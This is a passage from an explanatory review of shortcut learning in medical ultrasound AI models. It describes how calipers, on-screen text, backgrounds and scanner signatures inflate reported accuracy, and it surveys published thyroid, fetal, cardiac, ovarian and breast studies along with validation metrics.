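# Detecting Shortcut Learning in Ultrasound Models Before Adoption

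## What is shortcut learning, and what in an ultrasound image can serve as a shortcut?

Shortcut learning is when a machine-learning model relies on a cue that accompanies the right answer in its training data but is not what its makers want it to recognise. In *Removing confounding information from fetal ultrasound images*, Mikolaj, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained a neural network on ultrasound images with typed labels and measurement marks to identify which part of the fetus each image showed. The network correctly identified 97.0% of new images with these annotations and 85.6% without them, which suggests that it had learned to use the annotations as well as the anatomy.

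*Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) lists spurious correlations, confounders and Clever Hans behaviour as other names for shortcut learning. Clever Hans was a horse that appeared to do sums but was responding to its questioner's posture. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Clever Hans Effect in Medical Imaging*, Vásquez-Venegas, Wu and colleagues reviewed 173 papers from 2010 to 2024 and concluded that most machine-learning studies in medical imaging neither report shortcut learning nor test for it. A hospital that buys a model based on a published accuracy figure may therefore get one whose accuracy depends on another hospital's practices.

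### How an ultrasound image is made

An ultrasound probe contains piezoelectric crystals, which convert electrical signals into pulses of sound and the returning echoes back into electrical signals. The probe spends over 99% of its time receiving echoes, according to the American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP, 2020). The scanner calculates a reflector's depth from the delay of its echo and draws stronger echoes as brighter dots, producing what clinicians call a B-mode image (B for brightness). Echoes arise where sound passes between tissues with different acoustic impedances. *Intraoperative ultrasound in brain tumor surgery* gives impedance as Z = ρc, the density of the tissue times the speed of sound in it. A cavity full of uniform fluid returns almost no echoes, so it looks dark.

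Most echoes come from structures too small to show up individually. These echoes overlap and interfere, producing speckle, the grain that covers every ultrasound image. Its texture depends on the tissue, but also on the probe and the frequency.

Sound weakens as it travels, and high-frequency sound weakens fastest. According to *Thoracic Ultrasound*, a guide for non-radiologist doctors, a linear probe at around 5 to 13 MHz gives fine detail to a depth of about 6 cm, while a convex probe at 1 to 5 MHz reaches 15 to 18 cm with coarser detail. Besides choosing a probe, operators set the image depth, the gain (overall amplification) and the time-gain compensation, which boosts late echoes because they come from deeper tissue. Many start from a preset, a set of these values that the manufacturer supplies for a given organ.

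These choices vary even within one department using one model of scanner. Matthias, Panebianco and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Machine Settings on Ultrasound Assessment of B‐lines*, reviewed 174 heart-and-lung examinations from one such emergency department. Operators had imaged the lungs with the cardiac preset in 50.0% of them, the lung preset in 36.2% and the abdominal preset in 11.5%. The differences are greater between manufacturers, because each has its own grey map (the rule that turns echo strength into a shade of grey) and its own way of processing the echoes after they arrive.

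The echoes fill only part of the screen, an often fan-shaped area called the sector. On the black background around it, the scanner prints its model name, its settings and sometimes a small icon of the body part. When the operator finds a useful view, they freeze the picture and add a typed label and calipers, which are pairs of small crosses between which the scanner measures a distance. All of this is exported as one grid of pixels, so a neural network gets no separate record of which pixels show echoes and which show added text or marks.

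### How shortcuts differ from other failures

*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines shortcut learning as reliance on an accessible cue that does not represent the intended clinical relation and that fails when it is removed, reversed or carried to a new setting. Calipers disappear if the model runs on live video, because operators add them after freezing the image. The link between scanner and cancer reverses if one hospital keeps its best machine in the cancer clinic and another keeps it for routine screening. A typed abbreviation may mean something else in another country.

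A toy experiment shows why such a cue can escape notice. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than guessing when the shapes moved, because it had learned location and ignored shape. At least three rules fitted the training pictures: classify by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (moons were smaller). All three work equally well on test pictures from the same source, so the network's score on those pictures can't be used to determine which rule it follows. A larger dataset doesn't help by itself if every additional picture has the same layout.

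Unlike shortcut learning, overfitting is caught by an ordinary test. An overfitted model has learned accidental details of its training images. For example, a network might memorise the speckle in each training scan of a breast lump, along with the diagnosis. The next patient's speckle is new, so the network fails even if that patient was scanned at the same clinic on the same machine. A network that relies on the clinic's caliper marks would pass the same test, because the marks are still associated with the diagnosis in the clinic's new scans.

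Domain shift means any difference between the training data and the data in use, and it can lower accuracy even when the model uses no shortcut. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* (2026) reports a possible example in SonoBase, a model that outlines structures in ultrasound images. On a set of kidney images, with a point as the prompt, SonoBase's accuracy was 78.3% on images from Acuson scanners and 35.6% on images from Toshiba scanners. Its developers think the cause is probably image quality. With a box as the prompt, accuracy was between 87.8% and 89.2% on every make of scanner, although a box gives the model much of the answer. Poorer images would be enough to explain the gap between Acuson and Toshiba, but these results don't rule out a shortcut.

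Domain adaptation, a common treatment for domain shift, may not fix shortcut learning. It adjusts a trained model to the look of new images. Lin, Weng and colleagues (2024) point out in *Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Segmentation* that this assumes the model learned patterns worth transferring. A model that learned to rely on calipers may have little knowledge of anatomy to adapt.

In confounding, a third factor influences both the cue and the label, so the two are correlated although neither causes the other. In Müller and Berens's causal diagram, a confounder influences two labels, the image shows traces of both, and a model takes the shortcut when it predicts one label from the traces of the other. The fetal images of Mikolaj and colleagues contain an example. A sonographer who finds a good view of the femur freezes it and measures it, while a poor view tends to stay unmarked. On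 a quality scale from 0 to 10, the marked femur images averaged 5.13 and the unmarked ones 4.46, so a model that grades image quality could rely on the marks. The same confounder complicates the comparison of 97.0% with 85.6%, because the unmarked images are harder to read to begin with. Still, retraining on images with the marks painted over closed more than half of that gap.

Confounding makes a shortcut available, but a model may not use it. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* therefore distinguishes shortcut learning from spurious correlation, which can exist in a dataset without affecting a model's predictions. Even when a model's internal features reveal the scanner or the hospital, its predictions may not depend on that information.

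### Four groups of cues

**On-screen marks** correlate with the label because a clinician who already had an opinion put them there. A typed "femur" gives the label directly. Calipers give it less directly, because their number and layout depend on what the sonographer is measuring and so reveal a good deal about the view. In diagnostic work, the operator is more likely to measure a suspicious-looking lump than normal tissue, so the presence of a mark is itself a sign of suspicion. Marking habits also vary from place to place. *Automatic Detection and Measurement of Renal Cysts in Ultrasound Images* notes that there are no fixed rules for where the markers go, and that operators with different experience place them differently.

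The **acquisition signature** is the texture, scale, shape and grey levels that a scanner, probe, preset or hospital protocol leaves in its images. If a hospital has a large console in radiology and a handheld unit in intensive care, the sickest patients, who cannot travel, are scanned with the handheld unit. A model can then predict severe disease from the image texture. The same problem arises across hospitals when a specialist centre has both the newest scanners and the most advanced cases. Even one hospital can produce many different signatures. The breast images in *Application of YOLO-v7 and YOLO-v8 Transfer Learning Models in Breast Lesion Classification* came from a single centre with 19 machines from 7 manufacturers and 41 radiologists.

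Networks can detect these differences. *Weight Space Correlation Analysis* (2025) reports that standard image networks trained to identify the scanner, the hospital and the pixel spacing from fetal images did so with strong accuracy. Pixel spacing is the distance in the body that one pixel covers. It changes with the depth setting, so it can vary with the patient's size or the organ being examined, as well as with the machine.

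**Operator choices** leave no mark on the screen and are easy to overlook. An operator who suspects a lesion zooms in, centres it, and saves the frame that shows it best. The clearest demonstration of a centring shortcut comes from photographs of skin lesions, not ultrasound. Lin and colleagues found that a network trained on centred lesions had trouble outlining lesions near the edge of the picture. The network pads the border of each image with zeros during its calculations, and pixels near that padding had almost always been background in training. Randomly cropping the training pictures, which moves lesions off-centre, removed the problem.

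The choice of frames can also exclude some cases from a model's training data. For a study of kidney and gallbladder stones, Kim and Kim (2026), in *A Robust Rule-Based Framework for Stone Detection and Posterior Acoustic Shadow Localization*, selected kidney frames in which both the stone and the shadow behind it were visible. This is sensible for studying shadows, but a network trained only on such frames would have no examples of stones whose shadows lie out of view, and might learn to detect a stone only when its shadow is visible.

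**Patient and site traits** include age, body size, ethnicity and the hospital itself. They correlate with the label whenever a disease is more common in one group than another. In the best-known example, again from outside ultrasound, Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector for chest X-rays that learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token that staff place on the scan. The detector combined this with each hospital's pneumonia rate to make reasonably good predictions while learning little about the disease.

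This last group is also the hardest to judge, because some traits are legitimate evidence for a diagnosis. A short cervix is a recognised warning sign of preterm birth, so a model that predicts preterm birth should respond to it, but the prediction should not depend on the make of the scanner. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* warns that forcing a model to ignore a variable such as the hospital can remove a shortcut, suppress a real clinical difference, or do both.

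### When an artefact is a sign of disease

In ultrasound, an artefact is any image feature that comes from the way sound travels and has no matching structure in the body. Doctors rely on several of these artefacts.

A gallstone reflects or absorbs most of the sound that hits it, leaving a dark shadow behind it. Clinicians look for this shadow, and Kim and Kim cite studies in which its width matched the stone's size on CT better than the stone's bright outline did. They also built a rule-based detector and tested it with and without shadow information. In the images where experts were least confident, adding this information raised the share of kidney stones detected from 29% to 64%, and of gallbladder stones from 30% to 60%. The whole set had only 118 images, all from one scanner model, so the size of the gain is uncertain, though the physics gives reason to expect one. A pre-processing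 step that removed shadows as "artefacts" would therefore discard some of the best evidence in the image.

Air in the lung reflects nearly all the sound, so the image below the lung surface is mostly artefact. B-lines are bright vertical streaks that start at the lung surface and run to the bottom of the screen without fading. Three or more between two ribs count as "multiple B-lines", which in patients with heart failure point to fluid in the lungs, as *The Mechanisms Underlying Vertical Artifacts in Lung Ultrasound* explains. But the number of B-lines also depends on the machine's settings. Matthias and colleagues recorded the same lungs with usual and adjusted settings in 20 breathless patients, without moving the probe between the two clips. 14 experienced clinicians then compared the clips. With a curvilinear (convex) probe, 73.9% of the ratings found more B-lines under the adjusted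 settings and 2.1% found more under the usual ones.

Specialists disagree on the correct settings. Matthias and colleagues recommend switching off harmonic imaging, which builds the picture from echoes at multiples of the transmitted frequency, because B-lines show more clearly without it. *COVID-19 Pneumonia*, a paper on the disease's ultrasound signs, recommends leaving it on because turning it off is associated with more vertical artefacts. The paper adds that cardiac probes produce more B-lines than other probes. *Lung ultrasound* observes that the depth setting can also affect whether a streak meets the definition of a B-line, because a streak that reaches the bottom of the screen at one depth may stop short at another.

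A single B-line can be partly a sign of fluid and partly a product of the settings. If an emergency department examines breathless patients with cardiac probes, and an outpatient clinic examines healthy volunteers with linear ones, a model trained on images from both will overestimate how well B-lines predict disease. It would be using the same pixels as both a genuine sign and a shortcut.

### Whether the link would hold elsewhere

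A cue is a shortcut if its link with the disease would not hold at another site, with other staff, machines and patients, whether or not the cue is an artefact. The shadow behind a gallstone is not a shortcut, because stones block sound everywhere, but the grain of one ward's handheld scanner is. The link between a count of B-lines and disease holds at a second site only to the extent that the two sites use similar probes and settings.

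Researchers test models through internal validation, which uses new patients from the same sites as the training data, and external validation, which uses patients from other sites. Barrientos, Du and Dvornek (2026), in *Benchmarking Ultrasound Foundation Models for Fetal Plane Classification*, did both, training models on Spanish fetal images and testing them on other Spanish images and on an African cohort. They report F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls with missed cases and false alarms. One model, FetalCLIP, scored 0.9261 on the Spanish images and 0.9731 on the African ones. These scores are not directly comparable, because a score depends on how hard the test images are as well as on the model.

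The Dice score is the usual measure for models that outline an organ or a lesion. It is twice the area that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their areas. Two outlines of 1,000 pixels each that share 800 pixels score 0.8. Lin and colleagues used the Dice score to show that a model's outline of a fetal organ shifts as the operator adds marks to a frozen image.

Many papers on models that detect a disease report the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The AUC is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to a randomly chosen healthy one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking. The AUC does not measure how the model arrives at its ranking, so a high AUC can depend partly on a shortcut. In a study of chest X-rays, *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and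 colleagues (2022) trained networks to detect a collapsed lung, which doctors often treat with a chest drain. On images from the same source as the training data, the AUC was 0.85 when all the patients with a collapsed lung had drains and 0.77 when none had. On images from a different source, the AUCs were 0.81 and 0.66.

Hospitals everywhere put drains in collapsed lungs, so testing the networks at another hospital might not expose this shortcut. If most of the test patients had already been treated, the networks would have looked nearly as good as they did at the original site. They would still do worst on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. An external test therefore has to include images from a different stage of care as well as a different site. Calipers raise the same difficulty in ultrasound. Sonographers in many countries place them on a fetal femur, but they are missing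 from the live image, when an operator would want help finding the bone.

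## Which ultrasound models have been shown to rely on on-screen marks and backgrounds?

Researchers have shown that models relied on calipers and text when finding thyroid nodules, identifying fetal views and outlining fetal organs. In heart ultrasound, they found that one model used the text around the image and another used a dataset's general look to decide which structures to outline. The evidence on ovarian tumour models is mixed. Nobody appears to have published a direct test for breast or lung ultrasound.

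### Finding thyroid nodules

The largest effect was found in thyroid ultrasound. When clinicians find a thyroid nodule, they usually place two or four calipers at its edges. In *Texture Synthesis Based Thyroid Nodule Detection From Medical Ultrasound Images*, Yao, Yan and colleagues (2020) trained a network to draw a box around each nodule. A hospital in China supplied 2,459 images of 300 patients. The 1,791 training images came from old clinical records and had calipers on them. The team collected the other 668 images without marks, and clinicians then added marks to a second copy of each. The team tested the detector on both copies, so only the marks could account for a difference in its score.

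The detector's average precision was 99.49 out of 100 on the marked copies and 27.49 on the unmarked ones, and the share of nodules it found fell from 99.55% to 46.10%. Average precision rises as a detector finds more of the nodules and falls as it raises more false alarms. A predicted box counted as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least 30% of the total area the two boxes covered.

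Calipers touch the edges of a nodule, so a box drawn through them nearly matches the correct box around the nodule. Heat maps of the network's internal activity also highlighted the calipers. Testing only on marked images would have made the detector look almost perfect, although it was meant to find nodules that no clinician had marked yet.

Yao and colleagues then altered the training images in three ways and tested each new detector on the unmarked images. Erasing the marks by hand in Photoshop raised the score to 83.37. Erasing them with an inpainting network, which fills gaps to match their surroundings, raised it to 89.61. Deleting some of the real calipers and scattering fake ones elsewhere gave 76.16. The detector trained on scattered marks still scored 98.64 on marked images, so it probably still used them. At least one real caliper remained beside each nodule, which may be why scattering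 reduced the detector's reliance on calipers without eliminating it.

In a second experiment, the network had to decide whether a small crop of an image contained a nodule. This time the training crops without nodules had fake marks, so the presence of a mark did not indicate a nodule. Accuracy still fell from 98.41% when all the test crops had marks to 64.46% when none did. About half the crops contained nodules, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Some of the drop may have come from subtle differences between real and fake marks, and some from the unfamiliar look of unmarked crops.

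A training method called the variational information bottleneck almost eliminated the loss. If X is the image, Y the label and Z the network's internal summary of the image, the method looks for the summary that maximises

I(Z, Y) − β I(Z, X).

I is mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and β sets the balance between the two terms. Training rewards the network for keeping information that helps predict the label and penalizes it for keeping any other detail. With this method, accuracy was 95.41% on marked crops and 95.85% on unmarked ones. The formula doesn't distinguish marks from anatomy. If only the nodule crops had carried marks, the marks would have been excellent predictors of the label, and training would have favored keeping them. The fake marks in the training data were therefore probably essential to the result.

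All the images came from one hospital, and Yao and colleagues don't report whether any patient's images appeared in both the training and test sets. Such overlap would raise the scores on marked and unmarked images alike, so it would not explain a 72-point gap.

*Deep-Learning Algorithm for Indeterminate Thyroid Nodules* (2026) describes a study of 466 nodules that deliberately used images with calipers. A detector located the calipers, and the software cropped a square extending 32 pixels beyond them. Technologists had measured the nodules whatever the eventual diagnosis, so the presence of calipers would be a poor clue to whether a nodule was cancerous. However, the system depends on a person having first found and measured the nodule, so its accuracy may not carry over to unmarked images.

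### Identifying views of the fetus

The marks had a smaller effect in the fetal study by Mikolaj and colleagues, and measuring it was harder because the marked and unmarked test images showed different scans. The images came from a national screening programme. In the third trimester, sonographers estimate a fetus's weight from views of its head, abdomen and femur. The network sorted images into these three views and "other". Mikolaj and colleagues trained it on 2,830 images, all with marks, and repeated the training ten times with different samples.

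They then compared six ways of removing the marks. The marks inside the sector were always yellow, so for the four simplest methods they selected the yellow pixels, blanked out everything outside the sector, and did one of the following:

- covered each mark with a black box;
- filled the area with random noise that matched the brightness of the surrounding pixels;
- used bilinear interpolation, which blends the values of nearby pixels across the gap;
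- used fast marching, which fills the gap from its edge inwards.

The other two methods used neural networks to redraw the image without marks. One was a U-Net, a common design for producing one image from another. The other was a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones.

The table shows the average accuracy of the view classifier after training on each version of the images.

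| Training images | Marked test images | Unmarked test images | Images from another country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, with marks | 97.0% | 85.6% | 80.5% |
| Black boxes | 96.3% | 91.7% | 79.2% |
| Noise | 95.8% | 92.9% | 80.6% |
| Interpolation | 96.1% | 93.7% | 80.3% |
| Fast marching | 96.7% | 93.8% | 80.8% |
| U-Net | 96.5% | 93.8% | 79.4% |
| GAN | 95.9% | 92.7% | 80.4% |

Every method raised accuracy on the unmarked images by at least 6 points and lowered it on the marked ones by about 1 point or less. Black boxes helped least. They hide the text but still show how many marks there were and where, which is much of what calipers reveal about the view. The simple methods did as well as the neural networks, perhaps because they did not change the rest of the image.

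The unmarked images were of lower quality in all three views, but that can't explain the improvement after cleaning, because cleaning changed only the training images, not the unmarked test images. Cleaning with fast marching shrank the gap between marked and unmarked images from 11.4 points to 2.9, and lower quality may explain much of the remaining gap.

Cleaning made almost no difference to accuracy on the 9,056 unmarked images from another country, and accuracy there stayed below 94%. Reliance on marks was therefore not the main reason for the low accuracy. The foreign images included second-trimester scans, which were absent from the training data. Almost half of the foreign images belonged in the "other" category, compared with about a tenth of the home test images, and that category probably contained different views in the two sets.

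Adding unmarked images to the training data helped less than one might expect. When 23% of the original training images had no marks, accuracy was 87.4% on the unmarked home images and 84.7% on the foreign ones. Removing the marks from the remaining training images raised accuracy on the home images to as much as 94.7%, but lowered it on the foreign images to between 80.9% and 83.1%, depending on the method. The drop was statistically significant only for black boxes and the U-Net, and Mikolaj and colleagues don't explain it. It is a reason to test a model on outside data before assuming that cleaning its training images has improved it.

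### Outlining fetal organs

A segmentation model, which outlines a structure pixel by pixel, might learn an organ's shape reasonably well and still fail to outline it when the usual on-screen marks are missing. Segmentation once seemed safer from shortcuts than classification because a caliper pattern may be enough to identify a view as "femur" but gives only a few points on the bone's outline. Lin and colleagues point out that this argument applies only to false positives, where a model outlines something that isn't there.

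To test this, the researchers trained a segmentation network on third-trimester images with marks. The full set had 3,775 images covering 13 structures in views of the fetal head, abdomen and femur and the mother's cervix. A doctor drew the reference outlines and an expert checked them. The researchers held back a tenth of the images and tested the network on these twice, once unaltered and once with the marks painted out.

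Lin and colleagues also used 110 screen recordings from one hospital, 100 of fetal examinations and 10 of the cervix. In each recording, the sonographer froze the image and then added text and calipers. The echoes in a frozen image don't change, so the network's outline shouldn't change either. The researchers measured the overlap between the network's outlines before and after the marks appeared, and repeated the measurement with a second network trained on cleaned images. All the figures below are Dice scores out of 100.

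| View | Accuracy with marks | Accuracy with marks painted out | Agreement on frozen image, original network | Agreement on frozen image, network trained on cleaned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 76.97 | 70.85 | 89.07 | 98.39 |
| Abdomen | 82.06 | 78.85 | 94.75 | 98.53 |
| Femur | 93.82 | 91.84 | 91.51 | 95.38 |
| Cervix | 76.29 | 71.81 | 82.42 | 97.00 |

Painting out the marks lowered accuracy by 2 points for the femur and 6 for the head. These losses are much smaller than in the thyroid study, which fits the idea that marks help a network identify what to outline more than they help it place the outline. Some of the loss may also come from the painting itself, because the original network was not trained on painted-over images and traces of the painting could have caused errors.

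The recordings avoid that problem because nobody painted anything out. The original network's agreement on the femur averaged 91.51, but the standard deviation was 19.6. Because no score can exceed 100, a spread that wide means the outline changed drastically in at least a few recordings, despite the high average. The cervix figures come from only 10 recordings, and all 110 recordings came from one hospital.

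Agreement doesn't measure accuracy, because a network that drew the same wrong outline before and after the marks appeared would score 100. Lin and colleagues describe the network trained on cleaned images as both better and more stable, but the recordings support only the claim that it is more stable. That evidence is still useful to anyone buying software that highlights organs during a live scan.

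### Recognising views of the heart from the background

In the fetal and thyroid studies, the most troublesome marks lay on top of the anatomy, but text outside the sector can cause similar problems. This text varies with the manufacturer, the software and the operator, and if some of it appears more often with one view of the heart, a network can use it to identify that view. In *BackMix*, Bransby, Beqiri and colleagues (2024) studied networks that identify heart views, a step software must complete before it can measure anything. Heat maps of a network trained in the ordinary way highlighted text in the background.

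BackMix breaks this link by changing the training images. The software separates a training image into its sector and its background, then places the sector on the background of another training image chosen at random. The new image keeps the label of its sector. A view of all four chambers of the heart may appear with text from a view of two chambers, and over many swaps the background stops predicting the view. The software needs to know where the sector is during training, but the finished network runs on ordinary images.

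Bransby and colleagues trained a network on 14,569 images from Tufts Medical Center in Boston. They tested it on 1,815 more from Tufts and on 2,565 from WASE Normals, a collection from healthy volunteers at 18 sites in 15 countries. With ordinary training, accuracy was 97.7% at Tufts and 88.7% on WASE Normals. With BackMix, it was 96.9% and 92.4%. One would expect this pattern if the backgrounds had been helping the network at Tufts and misleading it at other sites, though the loss at Tufts is only about 15 images, compared with a gain of about 95 on WASE Normals.

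Blacking out the background during training was less effective than swapping it, with 96.2% accuracy at Tufts and 89.8% on WASE Normals. Bransby and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between training and use, because real images still have text around the sector. Swapped backgrounds look like real ones, so they avoid this mismatch. Swapping backgrounds in only 5% of the training images, which takes much less preparation, still gave 90.8% accuracy on WASE Normals, and giving those images extra weight raised it to 91.4%.

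This evidence of reliance is less direct than the thyroid study's, because Bransby and colleagues inferred it from heat maps and the effect of retraining. They didn't report how the ordinary network performed on the same images with their backgrounds removed or exchanged. The share of heat-map highlighting that fell inside the sector rose from 77.9% to 86.2% on the Tufts images. Swapping backgrounds also adds variety to the training data, which could help a network even if it had not been using a shortcut. Variety probably isn't the whole explanation, because randomly rearranging the background pixels also adds variety and raised outside accuracy by only 1.2 points.

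Two of the paper's reviewers objected that the experiments used only one network design, ResNet18. Bransby and colleagues replied that the problem lies in the data and doesn't depend on the design. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. All six authors worked at Ultromics, an Oxford company, and they declared no competing interests. WASE Normals is proprietary, so outside researchers can't freely repeat the test that produced the most impressive result. It also includes data only from healthy volunteers, so it is unclear how well the method works on diseased hearts.

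### When a dataset's look predicts its labels

Removing the background doesn't remove every cue of this kind. In *Label Dropout*, Islam, Puyol-Antón and colleagues (2024) found a shortcut in a heart segmentation model after they had already removed the area outside the sector. They wanted one model to outline the left ventricle, the muscle around it, and the left atrium. To get enough variety, they combined three public datasets. CAMUS (1,000 images) and Unity Imaging (400 images) had outlines of all three structures, but EchoNet Dynamic (20,048 images) had outlines of only the ventricle.

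Ordinary training treats any area without an outline as background, so it penalises a model for correctly finding the atrium in an EchoNet image, where nobody outlined it. The datasets also differ in contrast, brightness and sector shape. The model learned to outline all three structures in images that looked like CAMUS or Unity and only the ventricle in images that looked like EchoNet.

An ordinary test would probably have missed this failure. EchoNet's test images, like its training images, have no outlines of the muscle or the atrium, so leaving out those structures doesn't lower a model's score. Islam and colleagues noticed the problem by looking at the model's output. To measure it, they had a trained observer outline the missing structures in 20 EchoNet images, and a cardiologist checked the outlines.

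An existing technique called adaptive loss handles incomplete labels by leaving a structure out of the penalty calculation wherever its outline is missing. In a controlled experiment, the researchers used CAMUS alone and deleted the outline of the heart muscle from half the training images. A model trained on complete outlines had an average Dice score of 0.873. With the deletions, ordinary training gave 0.803 and adaptive loss gave 0.863, so adaptive loss nearly made up for the missing outlines.

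It didn't do so when the researchers combined the datasets. On the 20 EchoNet images, the model trained with adaptive loss scored 0.892 for the ventricle but only 0.319 for the muscle and 0.553 for the atrium. The difference between the two experiments supports the researchers' explanation. The model could tell from an image's appearance whether a muscle outline was missing in the combined data, but not in the CAMUS experiment, where images with and without outlines looked alike.

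Their remedy, label dropout, randomly deletes outlines from the fully labelled images during training. Some CAMUS images then also lack an atrium outline, so an image's appearance becomes a less reliable guide to whether the outline exists. The researchers first tried this on CAMUS and Unity together, after removing every atrium outline from Unity's training images. On the Unity test images, the Dice score for the atrium was 0.71 without label dropout and about 0.8 with it, compared with 0.83 for a model trained on complete outlines. Deleting outlines with a probability of only 10% produced most of the gain.

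With all three datasets, label dropout raised the muscle score on the EchoNet images from 0.319 to 0.518 and the atrium score from 0.553 to 0.689. A score of 0.518 is still poor, and 20 images are too few for a precise estimate. The experiments show that a model can learn the labelling habits of whoever prepared its data, even when the images contain no text or calipers, but they don't identify which visual feature the model used to recognise a dataset.

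### Ovarian, breast and lung ultrasound

Marks may also interfere with a model without serving as a shortcut. In *Ovarian tumor diagnosis using deep convolutional neural networks*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2022) used 1,613 images from one hospital in Seoul to train networks to recognise normal ovaries, three types of benign tumour, and malignant tumours. They removed calipers and text with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it, here without the marks, and compared the same type of classifier with and without this step.

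Removing the marks raised the share of malignant tumours detected from 71.48% to 86.67%, and the AUC for malignancy from 0.9093 to 0.9406. Heat maps suggested that the classifier trained on marked images was often responding to the marks or to other irrelevant areas. All the images came from the same hospital, so any link between the marks and the diagnosis should have held in the test images too, and a helpful shortcut would have raised that classifier's score. It did worse, so the marks seem to have mainly interfered with classification. Jung and colleagues had no test set of images saved without marks, so their results don't show how either classifier would perform on such images.

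Breast ultrasound researchers have more often warned that models may rely on on-screen marks than tested whether they do. In *BUSClean*, Bunnell, Hung and colleagues (2024) warn that a lesion-detection model may learn to find calipers instead of lesions, and that a cancer-diagnosis model may learn to treat text as a sign of cancer. They also note that many papers based on BUSI, a widely used public set of breast images, don't mention removing calipers. This shows that the risk is common, but not how many of the models rely on the marks.

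In *Latent-CURE for Breast Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), a study of 666 cases, physicians cropped the images by hand "to prevent shortcut learning". Cropping removes text near the edge of the screen, but it can leave calipers in the image because they sit at the border of a lesion.

Li, Niu and colleagues (2025) may have trained a breast ultrasound model on images that included the diagnosis. *An efficient deep learning strategy for accurate and automated detection* describes a preparation step called label overlay, which adds diagnostic labels to the BUSI images. The model's accuracy was 97.5% on the validation images, which developers use to choose between versions of a model, and 56.4% in an independent test. A model that relied on the labels would show this kind of drop, but so would an overfitted one. Li and colleagues don't explain clearly what the overlay consisted of, and they didn't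 test the model with and without it, so the study gives reason to suspect that the model relied on the labels but doesn't show that it did.

The closest substitute comes from mammography, which uses X-rays. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023) examined the markers that label each view, the dataset, the type of examination and the scanner model as possible shortcuts. The data included 120,112 examinations from the United States, of which 3,467 showed cancer (about 3%), and 16,693 from the United Kingdom, of which 5,655 did (about 34%). On these figures, a model that identified only an image's country, and rated every British image as more suspicious, would have an AUC of about 0.77 without looking for cancer. Breast ultrasound datasets that combine hospitals with very different cancer rates would allow the same shortcut.

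No published study appears to have shown that a lung ultrasound model relies on on-screen marks. The nearest example involves anatomy and comes from *COVID-Net USPro* (2023), which describes a model that detects COVID-19 in lung images. A clinician reviewed heat maps of some of the model's predictions. In one image that the model labelled as COVID-19, the heat map highlighted a rib, which isn't a sign of the disease. In other images, it highlighted B-lines and solidified lung, which can be. One heat map doesn't establish that the model depends on ribs. The researchers would have had to hide the rib and see whether the prediction changed.

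## Why can a shortcut invalidate a study's endpoint when the model moves to a new site?

A study's endpoint is the quantity its conclusion is based on. Endpoint validity is the degree to which that quantity measures what the study claims. A shortcut reduces endpoint validity because the result then depends partly on the study's scanners, patients and habits, which a new site may not share.

A shortcut can invalidate the endpoint of a validation study or a clinical trial. In a validation study, the endpoint is the model's accuracy, and the usual claim is that the model recognises a disease. A shortcut leads to a wrong conclusion about the model. In a clinical trial, the model's output can itself be the endpoint. For example, a trial of a heart drug might use AI to measure ejection fraction, the share of the blood in the left ventricle that leaves with each beat, and a trial in pregnancy might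 use AI to estimate gestational age. If the model relies on a shortcut, the trial can reach a wrong conclusion about the treatment.

### When the endpoint is the model's accuracy

A useless model can get a respectable score. Suppose researchers test a model at two hospitals that use different scanners. The model has learned to recognise the scanner but nothing about anatomy, and it labels every image from scanner X diseased and every image from scanner Y healthy.

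| | Scanner | Diseased patients | Healthy patients | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | X | 500 | 500 | All diseased |
| Hospital B | Y | 100 | 900 | All healthy |
| Pooled | Both | 600 | 1,400 | |

The model flags 500 of the 600 diseased patients, so its sensitivity is 83.3%. It clears 900 of the 1,400 healthy patients, so its specificity is 64.3%.

Pairing every diseased patient with every healthy one to find the AUC gives 840,000 pairs. In 450,000 of them, the diseased patient comes from hospital A and the healthy one from hospital B, and the model ranks them correctly. In 50,000, the hospitals are reversed, and the model ranks the patients wrongly. In the other 340,000, both patients come from the same hospital and get the same score. Each tie counts as half a success, so the AUC is (450,000 + 170,000) / 840,000, or 0.74.

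Within either hospital, the model gives every patient the same score, so its AUC is 0.5 and it doesn't help the doctors there. The pooled AUC is above 0.5 only because disease is more common at hospital A. If 30% of the patients at each hospital had the disease, the pooled AUC would be 0.5 too.

Suppose a third hospital buys the model. The hospital uses scanner X, and 100 of its 1,000 patients have the disease. The model flags everyone, including the 900 healthy patients. Half of the flagged patients in the original study had the disease, but only one in ten does here. Sensitivity has risen to 100%, so the model would appear to have improved if a report gave only that figure. If the hospital used scanner Y instead, the model would miss all 100 patients with the disease.

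### Pooled and separate scores in mammography

Real models usually use both a shortcut and some signs of the disease, so they would score above chance even without the shortcut, and pooling sites inflates that score. The clearest measurements come from mammography, not ultrasound. Tsue and colleagues trained a model to detect breast cancer using images from an American hospital and a British database, after erasing the markers outside the breast. Its AUC was 0.945 on screening examinations from both countries together, but 0.838 on the American examinations alone and 0.892 on the British ones alone.

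The test set had 102 cancers and 11,491 non-cancers from the United States, and 590 cancers and 1,290 non-cancers from the United Kingdom. About 77% of the possible pairs of one cancer and one non-cancer therefore compare a British cancer with an American non-cancer. The model tended to give British images higher scores whether or not they showed cancer, so these pairs were easy to rank correctly.

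A pooled AUC is the average of the AUCs for the four types of pair, weighted by how common each type is. Tsue and colleagues report the AUC within each country and the difference between the two cross-country AUCs. The approximate cross-country AUCs in the table follow from those figures. The "balanced" model comes from a second round of training, in which the researchers sampled cancers equally from the two countries and did the same with non-cancers.

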